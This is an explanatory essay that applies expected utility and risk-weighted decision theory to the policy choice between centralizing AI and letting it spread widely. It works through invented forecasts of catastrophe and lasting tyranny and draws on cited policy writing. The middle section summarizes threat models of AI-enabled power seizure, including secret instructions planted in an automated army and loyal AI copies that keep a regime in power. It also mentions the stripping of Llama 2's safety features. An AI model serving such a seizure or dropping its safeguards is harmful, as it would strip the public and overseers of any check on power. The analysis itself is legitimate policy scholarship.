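# Risk tolerance and probability estimates in choosing between centralized and widely shared AI

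## What is risk tolerance, and how does it differ from a probability estimate?

Two people can accept the same forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) and want opposite policies. Suppose that Ruth and Omar both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% if a few supervised organizations hold the most capable AI systems, and at 5% if many people may build, hold and change them. They also agree on the chance of every other outcome. Ruth still wants to let the technology spread, while Omar wants to restrict it to a few organizations. They differ in risk tolerance, not in their probability estimates, so another year of forecasting research might not bring them any closer to agreement.

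Risk tolerance is how large a chance of bad outcomes someone will accept for given benefits. A probability estimate is a judgment about how likely something is to happen. The two are easy to confuse because a sentence like "a 5% risk is too high" combines an estimate of the risk (5%) with a judgment that it is unacceptable ("too high"). If Omar calls the spread of AI too dangerous and Ruth disagrees, a listener cannot tell whether he thinks catastrophe is more likely than she does, or thinks it is equally likely but is less willing to accept the risk.

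### Probability, outcome value and risk attitude

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has names for the parts of such a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* introduces them with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 60%. The walker can end up wet, dry but burdened with an umbrella, or dry without one.

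An outcome value, which economists and philosophers also call utility, is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, apart from how likely it is. Say the walker gives 0 to getting wet, 5 to being dry with the umbrella and 10 to being dry without it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o is a possible outcome, P is probability and U is the value of an outcome. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

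A second walker hears the same forecast and ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but minds getting wet less, scoring it 2, staying dry with the umbrella 4, and staying dry without it 8. Taking the umbrella yields 4, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. This walker should leave it at home, even though the chance of rain is the same.

Each set of values implies a tolerance for rain. The first walker does better without the umbrella only when the chance of rain is below 50%, and the second only when it is below about 67%. A forecast of 60% falls between these limits, so the walkers make different choices. At 30% or 80% they would have made the same choice and might not have noticed that their tolerances differ.

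Both walkers rank the outcomes in the same order, so a ranking alone is not enough to determine the advice. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter. For the first walker, being dry with the umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and for the second it lies a third of the way up. The values can be rescaled like temperatures, because moving the zero or changing the size of a degree does not alter the advice.

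Risk attitude is the extra or reduced weight that a person gives to worse outcomes, beyond their value and probability. A third walker might share the second one's values and agree that leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. This walker still takes it, because taking it guarantees a 4 and leaving it could end in a 2. Expected utility theory doesn't count this as a reason to take the umbrella. A rival rule, risk-weighted expected utility, can count it, because it applies a function to the probabilities that can give worse outcomes more weight.

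The first and third walkers look the same to an observer because both carry umbrellas. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rivals to the standard theory, illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who would each take one cup for certain over a coin flip between none and two. One would dislike a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants a guaranteed minimum. The first drinker has an unusual outcome value for coffee and the second has a cautious risk attitude, but a single choice does not show which is which. In everyday use, "risk tolerance" covers both.

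### Centralization and diffusion

Ruth and Omar disagree about which of two policy packages to choose, centralization or diffusion. Centralization keeps the most capable AI in the hands of a few supervised actors. A government could license developers, put the leading work into a single state project, or forbid companies from publishing their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Diffusion lets many actors build, hold and change capable AI. It usually includes open weights, which anyone can download, and light licensing.

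Many centralizing tools work through hardware, because chips are easier to find and withhold than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of these tools. A mild one would have cloud providers report how much computing power their customers use to train models. Stronger ones include an international registry of AI chips, controls that stop any one party from starting a risky training run alone, and a joint AI megaproject. Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these, if any, would be desirable. They also named two drawbacks of centralizing heavily. Powerful actors might use the state's new control for their own ends, and concentrated power has been used to suppress dissent in the past. And if few people can build on the best systems, the economy may grow less than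 it would with a wider market.

The United States moved somewhat toward centralization in 2026. Two of its most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, which *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes to the US government rather than to any technical or business cause. By late July, the government was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) notes that much was still unclear, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. In October, when the government had still not published the framework, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a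 licensing system in practice.

Amazon's Ergo is a current example of diffusion from the same country. Amazon (2026) released the model, which is built for software engineering and other multi-step office work, with open weights on December 1. Customers can download it, run it on their own hardware and customize it with their own data (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). On a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100. Two leading closed models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 85.3 and 80.8, but their predecessors scored 40.8 and 55.3. So anyone with suitable hardware can now own a model that outperforms the best closed models of the previous generation on that test.

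The two packages differ in how easily a government can reverse its decision. It can lift a restriction after 18 days, but Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses control of a model's weights once it has published them. The developer's safety measures may not survive either. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

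In practice, governments mix the packages. A country could license only the few most capable systems and leave smaller ones alone, which is close to Sastry and colleagues' recommendation that regulators exempt small-scale computing. Comparing two pure packages leaves out such mixtures but keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Risk assessment and risk management

Chemical regulators faced the difference between estimating a risk and accepting it long before anyone applied it to AI. By the early 1980s, American agencies had fought bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances that might cause cancer. Congress asked for a study of whether to move the scientific work out of the agencies that wrote the rules. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators came to call the Red Book.

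*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of a National Academies report, divides regulatory decisions into two activities. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe a harm. For a chemical, the assessor asks whether it causes a disease, how the disease rate changes with the dose, and how much of the chemical people encounter, then combines the answers into an estimate of the expected harm. Risk management weighs the possible responses and selects one, taking engineering, cost and politics into account. According to the chapter, this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about how acceptable the risk is and how reasonable the cost of controlling it.

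For AI, estimating the 1% and the 5% is risk assessment, and deciding whether to accept either risk is risk management. Regulators sometimes make that decision in advance by setting an acceptable-risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability of a given harm. Assessors can also estimate part of a disaster's severity, such as how many people it would kill. But how bad those deaths would be, compared with people surviving under a dictatorship in some other future, is a value judgment that the evidence can't settle.

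The National Research Council wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities, but it advised against giving them to separate organizations. Assessors need to know what decisions their work will serve, and a separate body would respond more slowly to the agencies' needs. The Council also saw that policy choices enter assessment itself, as in estimates of cancer risk at low doses. The largest animal study at the time used 24,000 animals to look for the dose that raised tumor incidence by 1%, but agencies cared about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. To estimate risks that small, an assessor must extend a curve below the range of the data, where several curves that fit the data about equally well give very different answers. Biology rules out some of these curves, but choosing the more cautious of the rest is partly a policy decision.

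Forecasters of AI catastrophe have less evidence to extrapolate from than toxicologists do, so the severity of an outcome can more easily distort their probability estimates. Someone who raises a probability because the outcome would be terrible counts the harm twice, once in the probability and again in the value assigned to the outcome. Comparing two people's risk tolerance therefore requires estimates that neither person has raised in this way.

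The distinction lasted, and the US environmental regulator, the EPA, has written that it integrated the report's principles into its own practice. But the Council expected regulatory controversy to continue even if risk assessment improved considerably, because assessment is only one element in a decision. Ruth and Omar are an extreme case, since they agree completely on the assessment and still disagree about the decision.

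### The shared forecast

Here is the full forecast they agree on, with a baseline set of outcome values. All the numbers are invented to show what happens when the probabilities stay fixed and the values change. They are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

The forecast has four possible futures. In a catastrophe, a disaster involving AI ends civilization. In a lasting tyranny, whoever controls AI uses it to hold power indefinitely. An ordinary good future brings steady benefits and no disaster. An exceptional future brings much faster gains, for instance in medicine and economic growth.

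| Outcome | Probability under centralization | Probability under diffusion | Baseline outcome value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 0 |
| Lasting tyranny | 9% | 1% | 60 |
| Ordinary good future | 90% | 44% | 90 |
| Exceptional future | 0% | 50% | 100 |

Ruth and Omar's dispute is purely about values only if they agree on both columns of probabilities. If they agreed only on a single figure, such as the chance of catastrophe under present policy, they could still disagree about how each package would change that figure and the other three. Which package is safer also depends on which outcomes one counts. Catastrophe is five times as likely under diffusion, but the two bad outcomes together have a 10% chance under centralization and only 6% under diffusion.

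On a scale where catastrophe is 0 and the exceptional future is 100, a value of 60 for tyranny means that the person would be indifferent between certain tyranny and a gamble with a 60% chance of the exceptional future and a 40% chance of catastrophe. A value of 90 for the ordinary good future means that the person would be indifferent between having that future for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the exceptional future and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Many people would refuse the second gamble. They either value the outcomes differently from the baseline or give extra weight to the worst outcome.

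On the baseline values, the expected utilities are:

Centralization: 0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.90 × 90 + 0 × 100 = 86.4

Diffusion: 0.05 × 0 + 0.01 × 60 + 0.44 × 90 + 0.50 × 100 = 90.2

Diffusion scores 3.8 points higher. The simplest way to see where the lead comes from is to measure how far each package falls short of 100, the score for a guaranteed exceptional future. Each outcome's share of the shortfall is its probability multiplied by its distance from 100.

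| Source of the shortfall | Centralization | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Lasting tyranny | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| An ordinary future instead of an exceptional one | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Total | 13.6 | 9.8 |

Centralization loses slightly fewer points than diffusion from catastrophe and tyranny, 4.6 against 5.4. Diffusion still scores higher overall because of foregone benefits, the good that a policy prevents or delays. Centralization rules out the exceptional future, and on these values it loses more points from that than from catastrophe and tyranny combined.

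Ruth holds the baseline values and maximizes expected utility, so she favors diffusion. Omar can accept every probability in the forecast and still disagree with her, because he may differ on any of three value inputs. First, he may rank the bad outcomes differently or see a larger gap between them, for example if he thinks catastrophe is far more than 60 points worse than tyranny. Second, he may have a different risk attitude. Even if he shares all of Ruth's outcome values, he may give a 5% chance of the worst outcome more than 5% of the weight in his decision. Third, he may put a lower value on the foregone benefits because he sees the exceptional future as barely better than the ordinary one, which removes most of diffusion's advantage in the third row. Any of these differences, if large enough, makes centralization the better choice for him. Different values can also strengthen the case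 for diffusion, since a person who dreads tyranny more than Ruth does will favor diffusion by a wider margin.

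## Which is worse, catastrophe from widely shared AI or tyranny from centrally controlled AI?

In the shared forecast, catastrophe is less likely under centralization than under diffusion, but lasting tyranny is more likely. If Ruth and Omar ignore the benefits of AI, each should prefer centralization only if they think catastrophe is more than twice as bad as tyranny.

### Why more actors can mean more risk

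The main argument against diffusion concerns the number of people who could cause a disaster. Suppose that n actors each hold a dangerous AI system, and that each has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe with it, whether by attacking others or by losing control of it. The chance that a given actor causes no catastrophe is 1 − p. If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them causes one is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one does is whatever remains:

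P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, ten actors create a risk of about 1%, a hundred create 9.5% and a thousand create about 63%. The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of actors at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%. Ten such actors would account for the shared forecast's 1% under centralization, and only 51 for its 5% under diffusion.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) bases a theory of civilization's fragility on this kind of reasoning. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through metal between two sheets of glass. No government could keep such a method secret for long or rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world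 of eight billion.

His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at stopping dangerous individuals and settling conflicts between states. He considers it an open question whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His definition of "devastation" also covers milder events than the catastrophe in the shared forecast, since it includes anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

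Bostrom suggests that halving the number of malicious people would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be, so devastating civilization might take thousands of attackers or only one. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one.

The number of capable actors also tends to rise even if no one decides to share AI, because a given system gets cheaper to build. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. If so, a government that wanted to hold n at ten would have to police cheaper and more common equipment every year.

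But the formula can overstate the danger, because the actors' chances may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI makes some terrible weapon easy to build, in which case each actor has a 1% chance of using it. Otherwise nobody can build it. Each actor's overall chance of causing a catastrophe is still 0.1%, but the total risk from a thousand actors is about 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that nobody can build the weapon.

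A shared cause can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires ten of the thousand actors to attack, as it might with bombs that each destroy one city, the chance is about one in ten million when the actors are independent. With the shared cause, it is above 5%, because a world in which the weapon is easy to build would have about ten attackers on average.

Better defenses lower p, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe. If they stopped 95% of attempts, p would fall from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the risk from a thousand actors would fall from 63% to about 5%. Sharing AI widely may help build such defenses, since it gives defenders the same AI as attackers. But an attacker who finds a way around a widely used defense can share the method with others, so many more attacks may succeed.

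Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would let a technology spread freely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI favors attackers in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. A virus can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure. Power and water systems may run outdated software for years because operators cannot interrupt service to update it or because its maker has gone out of business.

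Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the long run. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that cheap AI programming will let companies fix security flaws without giving up new features. A hospital that cannot afford a security team could have AI agents watch its network around the clock. Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that frequently updated software is easier to defend, so much of their disagreement with Barak concerns old infrastructure. Evidence on how quickly utilities patch their systems with AI's help could narrow that disagreement.

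### How a few controllers could take power and keep it

Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI could do these jobs instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several ways someone could exploit an automated army. A head of government could order it to keep them in office. An employee of the company that built it could plant secret instructions, or a foreign state could hack it. A leading AI company might build a force of its own. For more detail, the paper cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

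A tyrant could use AI in the civil service too. Barak worries about AI officials that would not leak, resign or alert the public if a government told them to pursue its opponents. Barak also thinks legislatures and courts have been much slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch, so they may fail to restrain the executive.

More actors can make tyranny less likely. One person might cause a catastrophe alone, but a would-be tyrant has to overcome everyone able to resist. Each additional group with comparable AI could be an opponent, though it might also try to take power itself. The shared forecast therefore gives tyranny a lower but nonzero chance under diffusion.

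The tyranny in the shared forecast lasts indefinitely, so seizing power is only the first step. The main totalitarian regimes of the 20th century did not last long. Hitler's fell in less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky. In excerpts from his work in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he argues that such a regime depends on finding successors who share its aims. While freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn about them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their commitment. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any move toward world government.

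AI might protect a tyranny from both internal opposition and foreign rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so its workers' loyalty would never fade. AI could also search surveillance data for dissenters, and advances in neuroscience might let rulers alter what people want. If one country grew much stronger than all the others combined, it could become a world government in practice, with no remaining rivals.

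Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and he made the estimate long before modern AI. He also warned in Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for such a government. Of the other global disasters he had read about, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. He would probably reject the shared forecast, so his opposition to central control does not depend only on how he ranks the two outcomes.

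### The exchange rate between catastrophe and tyranny

Catastrophe and lasting tyranny are tail outcomes, meaning unlikely outcomes of extreme severity. To compare them, measure how far each one falls below the ordinary good future, and call these distances L(catastrophe) and L(tyranny). Centralization removes 4 percentage points of catastrophe and adds 8 points of tyranny. On the tails alone, it is the better choice if

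0.04 × L(catastrophe) > 0.08 × L(tyranny)

Dividing both sides by 0.04 × L(tyranny) gives

L(catastrophe) / L(tyranny) > 2

The 2 is an exchange rate that comes entirely from the forecast. It is the 8 points of tyranny that centralization adds, divided by the 4 points of catastrophe it removes. If centralization instead removed 8 points of catastrophe and added 4 of tyranny, the exchange rate would be one half. The ratio on the left depends only on a person's values.

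On the baseline values, catastrophe is 90 points below the ordinary future and tyranny is 30 points below it. Catastrophe is three times as bad, so centralization does better when only these two outcomes are counted. It gains 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 points from fewer catastrophes and loses 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 points from more tyranny, for a net gain of 1.2. (Measuring from 100 gave a net gain of 0.8, because each disaster then also included the loss of the exceptional future.) Ruth still prefers diffusion because its 50% chance of an exceptional future is worth 5 points, which leaves centralization 3.8 points behind overall.

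Now suppose that someone would rather see civilization end than have it continue under a permanent tyranny. This person could give tyranny a value of 0 and catastrophe a value of 60, and leave the good futures at 90 and 100:

Centralization: 0.01 × 60 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.90 × 90 + 0 × 100 = 81.6

Diffusion: 0.05 × 60 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.44 × 90 + 0.50 × 100 = 92.6

Diffusion's lead grows from 3.8 points to 11, even though the probabilities don't change. The table compares these two sets of values with two others.

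| View | Value of catastrophe | Value of tyranny | Loss ratio | Centralization's gain on the tails | Centralization's total | Diffusion's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny is worse | 60 | 0 | 0.33 | −6.0 | 81.6 | 92.6 |
| Both are equally bad | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Baseline | 0 | 60 | 3 | +1.2 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Catastrophe is far worse | −120 | 60 | 7 | +6.0 | 85.2 | 84.2 |

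Omar could hold the view in the last row. The negative number only means that he places catastrophe further below the other outcomes than Ruth does. To prefer centralization despite losing 5 points of benefits, he must think catastrophe is at least 185 points worse than the ordinary future, more than six times the loss from tyranny.

He could not reach the same conclusion just by rating tyranny less harshly. Even if he thought tyranny was as good as the ordinary future, centralization would gain only 3.6 points from preventing catastrophes and still lose 5 points of benefits.

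The second row resembles a view common in writing about humanity's long-term future. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats human extinction and permanent dystopia as two forms of existential catastrophe. He describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world whose civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Someone who took "no value" literally would count both outcomes as total losses and consider only their combined probability. That person would choose diffusion because its combined probability is lower, even though it makes extinction more likely.

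The view in the first row was expressed in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". It does not always lead people to favor diffusion, because an official who dreads a foreign tyranny may want a powerful national project, even if a citizen who dreads a domestic one may want to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that similar reasoning could persuade officials to accept a double-digit percent chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

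### How bad would a lasting tyranny be?

How bad tyranny would be depends on what would happen, including how long the regime would last and whether people would recover afterward, and on how much value life would lose in the meantime.

Suppose someone cares about the next thousand years and counts each year equally. A catastrophe at the start destroys the value of all thousand years. If life under tyranny is worth half as much as ordinary life, a tyranny that lasts the whole time destroys 500 years' worth of value, so catastrophe is twice as bad. If the regime falls after a century and society recovers at once, tyranny destroys only 50 years' worth, so catastrophe is 20 times as bad. The table shows this ratio for each combination of assumptions.

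| Value of life under tyranny | Tyranny falls after 100 years | Tyranny lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half of ordinary life | 20 | 2 |
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |

The columns differ on how long the tyranny lasts, which is a question of fact, while the rows differ on a value. The fact matters more in this example, because the figures in both rows are well above the exchange rate of 2 if the tyranny ends within a century, and neither is above it if the tyranny lasts. But the 9% in Ruth and Omar's shared forecast refers to a tyranny without end, so they cannot share that forecast and disagree about how long the tyranny would last. If Omar thinks such a regime would soon collapse, he should lower that probability and add another outcome for a temporary tyranny.

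There is little evidence on how long a global tyranny could last. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no totalitarian state has come close to the global dominance it would need to be truly stable. A regime would have an even chance of surviving a thousand years only if its chance of falling averaged no more than about 0.07% a year. No totalitarian regime in history has been that secure, though none has had both loyal machines and no foreign rivals. In the online discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, one participant asked how oppression could plausibly last for more than a hundred generations. Another replied that rulers might use genetic engineering to make people docile, or read minds to detect revolts.

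How bad a catastrophe is also depends on whether civilization can recover. In the shared forecast, recovery is impossible because the catastrophe ends civilization. A disaster that met only Bostrom's lower threshold could leave 85% of people alive. If they rebuilt within a century, the disaster might be much less bad than a permanent tyranny.

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whose lives count. The philosopher Huemer (2020) calculates that if humanity survives for a million years at about its present size, 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. Caplan did a similar calculation for only the seven billion people alive when he was writing, and got an expected loss of 7,000 lives from a risk of the same size.

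Counting future people makes extinction look far worse, but it also makes permanent tyranny look worse, because those people would have to live under it. The ratio of the loss from extinction to the loss from tyranny might hardly change. If the tyranny were temporary, that ratio would rise sharply, because extinction would deprive every later generation of life, while the tyranny would harm only a few generations.

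People also disagree about what makes a life go well. According to the EA Forum's summary, Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that some people impose on others, and those that most of their inhabitants want. Rulers who could reshape preferences might create the last kind. More data about such a society would not settle a disagreement between someone who could value it highly because its people are satisfied and someone who prizes freedom and could give it almost no value.

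Barak would not call a future good if a small group of unelected people controlled it, even if everyone else were materially well off. A reader could accept all the predictions about AI in Barak's essay but reject this judgment, and prefer comfort under such a group to a small risk of extinction.

### Is concentrated control the safer choice?

In online debates about AI, some writers argue for restricting the technology from the beginning because they expect advanced AI to make weapons that no defense can stop. If it does, they argue, wide access would be safe only under intense surveillance, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

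They also think that a ruler with superintelligent AI might treat people well. Past rulers often caused suffering because they wanted wealth, feared rivals or received bad information from frightened advisers. A ruler with a loyal and honest AI would have fewer of these problems, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, so even slight concern for other people might be enough to make the ruler do it. One defender of this view puts the chance of a very bad outcome at between 1% and 10%, but is very uncertain.

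History gives some reason to doubt this. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the 20th century. He says they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A secure ruler with the same ambition would still have a reason to be cruel. Critics of concentrated power add that people behave decently partly because they depend on one another, and that a ruler with a robot army would depend on nobody. The worst such ruler might create a future worse than extinction, and a cautious person may give that possibility extra weight.

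This dispute is partly about facts, such as how rulers behave when their power is secure, and partly about whether it is bad to live at someone's mercy even if they are kind. On the shared forecast, centralization would not be the better choice even under a kind ruler, because of the benefits it gives up. Defenders of concentrated control would probably reject the forecast's zero chance of an exceptional future under centralization, because they expect a ruler with superintelligent AI to deliver exceptional benefits.

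Barak wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and opposes reserving the best AI for a chosen few because the press, the public and government oversight bodies need strong AI to detect abuses of power. Barak also argues that some of the riskiest uses, such as national security and building the next generation of AI, would continue under strict central control. Failures there could go unnoticed because those systems would lack the millions of users who can spot problems in a public one. Barak thinks a developer whose model is reliable enough for secret military work should be able to make it safe enough for the public.

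Some experts who support restrictions also reject a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, but they think a single national project to dominate AI would provoke rival states to sabotage or attack it. They favor a balance in which several powers deter one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise recommend that many parties, within and across countries, keep their access to the most advanced AI. These proposals are meant to keep the number of parties with advanced AI low enough to avoid the worst of the proliferation risk and high enough that no one can dominate the rest.

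Bostrom takes the case for control furthest without endorsing it. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for signs of an attack. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He acknowledges that despots could use such a system to protect themselves, and that even building one to keep in reserve would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch it on. He declines to say whether the protection would be worth that risk.

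He does suggest that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might make tyranny less likely by preventing a more dangerous one from being built in a panic. In a scenario Barak describes, such a panic begins when a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government responds by withdrawing all new models from general use, and only AI companies and national security agencies keep access to the best systems. If diffusion is likely to end this way, the shared forecast's 1% chance of tyranny under diffusion is too low, and centralization would add fewer than 8 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. The exchange rate would then fall below 2, so a person could prefer centralization on the tails without thinking catastrophe quite so much worse than tyranny.

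## Is it rational to give the worst outcomes extra weight?

So far, Omar has reached a different policy from Ruth's only by valuing the outcomes differently. He could also agree with her about how good or bad every outcome is, but let a 5% chance of catastrophe count for more than 5% in his decision. Under expected utility theory, this is a mistake. Decision theorists have argued about this since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many sensible people depart from the theory.

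### The Allais paradox

Before drawing one of 100 lottery tickets, a person must choose between two ways of paying out the prizes. In a separate choice, the same person must pick between two other ways.

| Option | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
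| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Buchak (2017) writes in *Replies to Commentators* that people typically take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Their reasons sound sensible. In the first choice they can have a fortune for certain, so they see no reason to risk leaving with nothing. In the second they will probably win nothing either way, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

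No set of outcome values fits both choices. Let $0 have a value of 0, $1 million a value of a, and $5 million a value of b. Someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the guaranteed million must have

a > 0.89a + 0.10b, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.10b

Preferring the riskier option in the second choice requires

0.10b > 0.11a

Preferences that give the worst outcomes extra weight conflict with expected utility theory. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, lists three ways to respond: reject the theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the choices so that the theory fits them.

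The table shows why defenders of the theory call the preferences irrational. The two choices differ only in the column for the 89 tickets, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. Under the theory's independence axiom, people should ignore whatever two options have in common, and anyone who does will choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times. Buchak replies that the 89 tickets matter because they determine whether the safe option guarantees a million or leaves a large chance of nothing.

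Experiments give Buchak some support. She cites a 1968 study in which MacCrimmon asked people to make the choices in Allais's problem and then pick the more logical of two written arguments. About 40% showed the Allais pattern, but 80% picked the argument for it. In a second experiment, 50% picked that argument. Oliver (2003) replaced the money with health outcomes, and 14 of 38 participants showed the Allais pattern. Seven of the 14 explained both choices. Two seemed to give worse outcomes extra weight, two seemed to value the outcomes differently from one choice to the next, and three seemed to do some of both. The samples are small, but the results suggest that some people are deliberately cautious about risk and that others show the same pattern for less defensible reasons.

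### Caution that diminishing value cannot explain

People can also refuse a gamble because extra goods matter less to them the more they have. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, gives the example of someone who has $100 and values money at its square root. A coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √300 + 0.5 × √0, or about 8.7. Keeping the $100 has a utility of √100 = 10, so this person should refuse the bet. Expected utility theory permits this refusal, and economists represent the same idea in growth models by curving the utility function. The shared forecast already accounts for this diminishing value. The exceptional future may be many times richer than the ordinary one, but its outcome value is only 10 points higher.

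Diminishing value explains caution about small bets poorly. Thoma cites a result by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at any level of wealth. They must then also refuse any even bet that could lose them $100, even if they could win a billion. To make the small bet unattractive at every level of wealth, the value of each extra dollar has to fall so quickly that a vast prize adds almost nothing. Few people are that cautious about large bets. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes Rabin's work as strong evidence that plausible caution has some source besides diminishing value.

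Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses a birdwatcher named Sheila to separate risk aversion from diminishing value. Every new species gives her the same pleasure. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the chances are even. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. Choosing the first still seems rational, and diminishing value cannot be the reason, because Sheila's hundredth species is worth as much to her as her first.

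### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for Sheila's choice. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, has a person rank an act's possible outcomes from worst to best and start with the value of the worst, which is the least the act can deliver. The person then adds each improvement on that minimum, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well:

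REU(A) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome of act A, uₙ is the value of the best, and P₂ is the probability of getting an outcome worth at least u₂. The risk function r expresses the person's risk attitude. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 99% chance gets a weight of 98%, one with a 50% chance gets 25%, and one with a 10% chance gets 1%. Someone with this function cares mostly about what is nearly certain. The function r(p) = √p gives improvements more weight than their probabilities, which suits a person drawn to long shots.

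Buchak illustrates the rule with a choice between a dull but stable job, worth 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, worth 1, a 50% chance of moderate success, worth 4, a 29% chance of great success, worth 6, and a 1% chance of amazing success, worth 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so someone who maximizes expected utility should just prefer it. With r(p) = p², its value is

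1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

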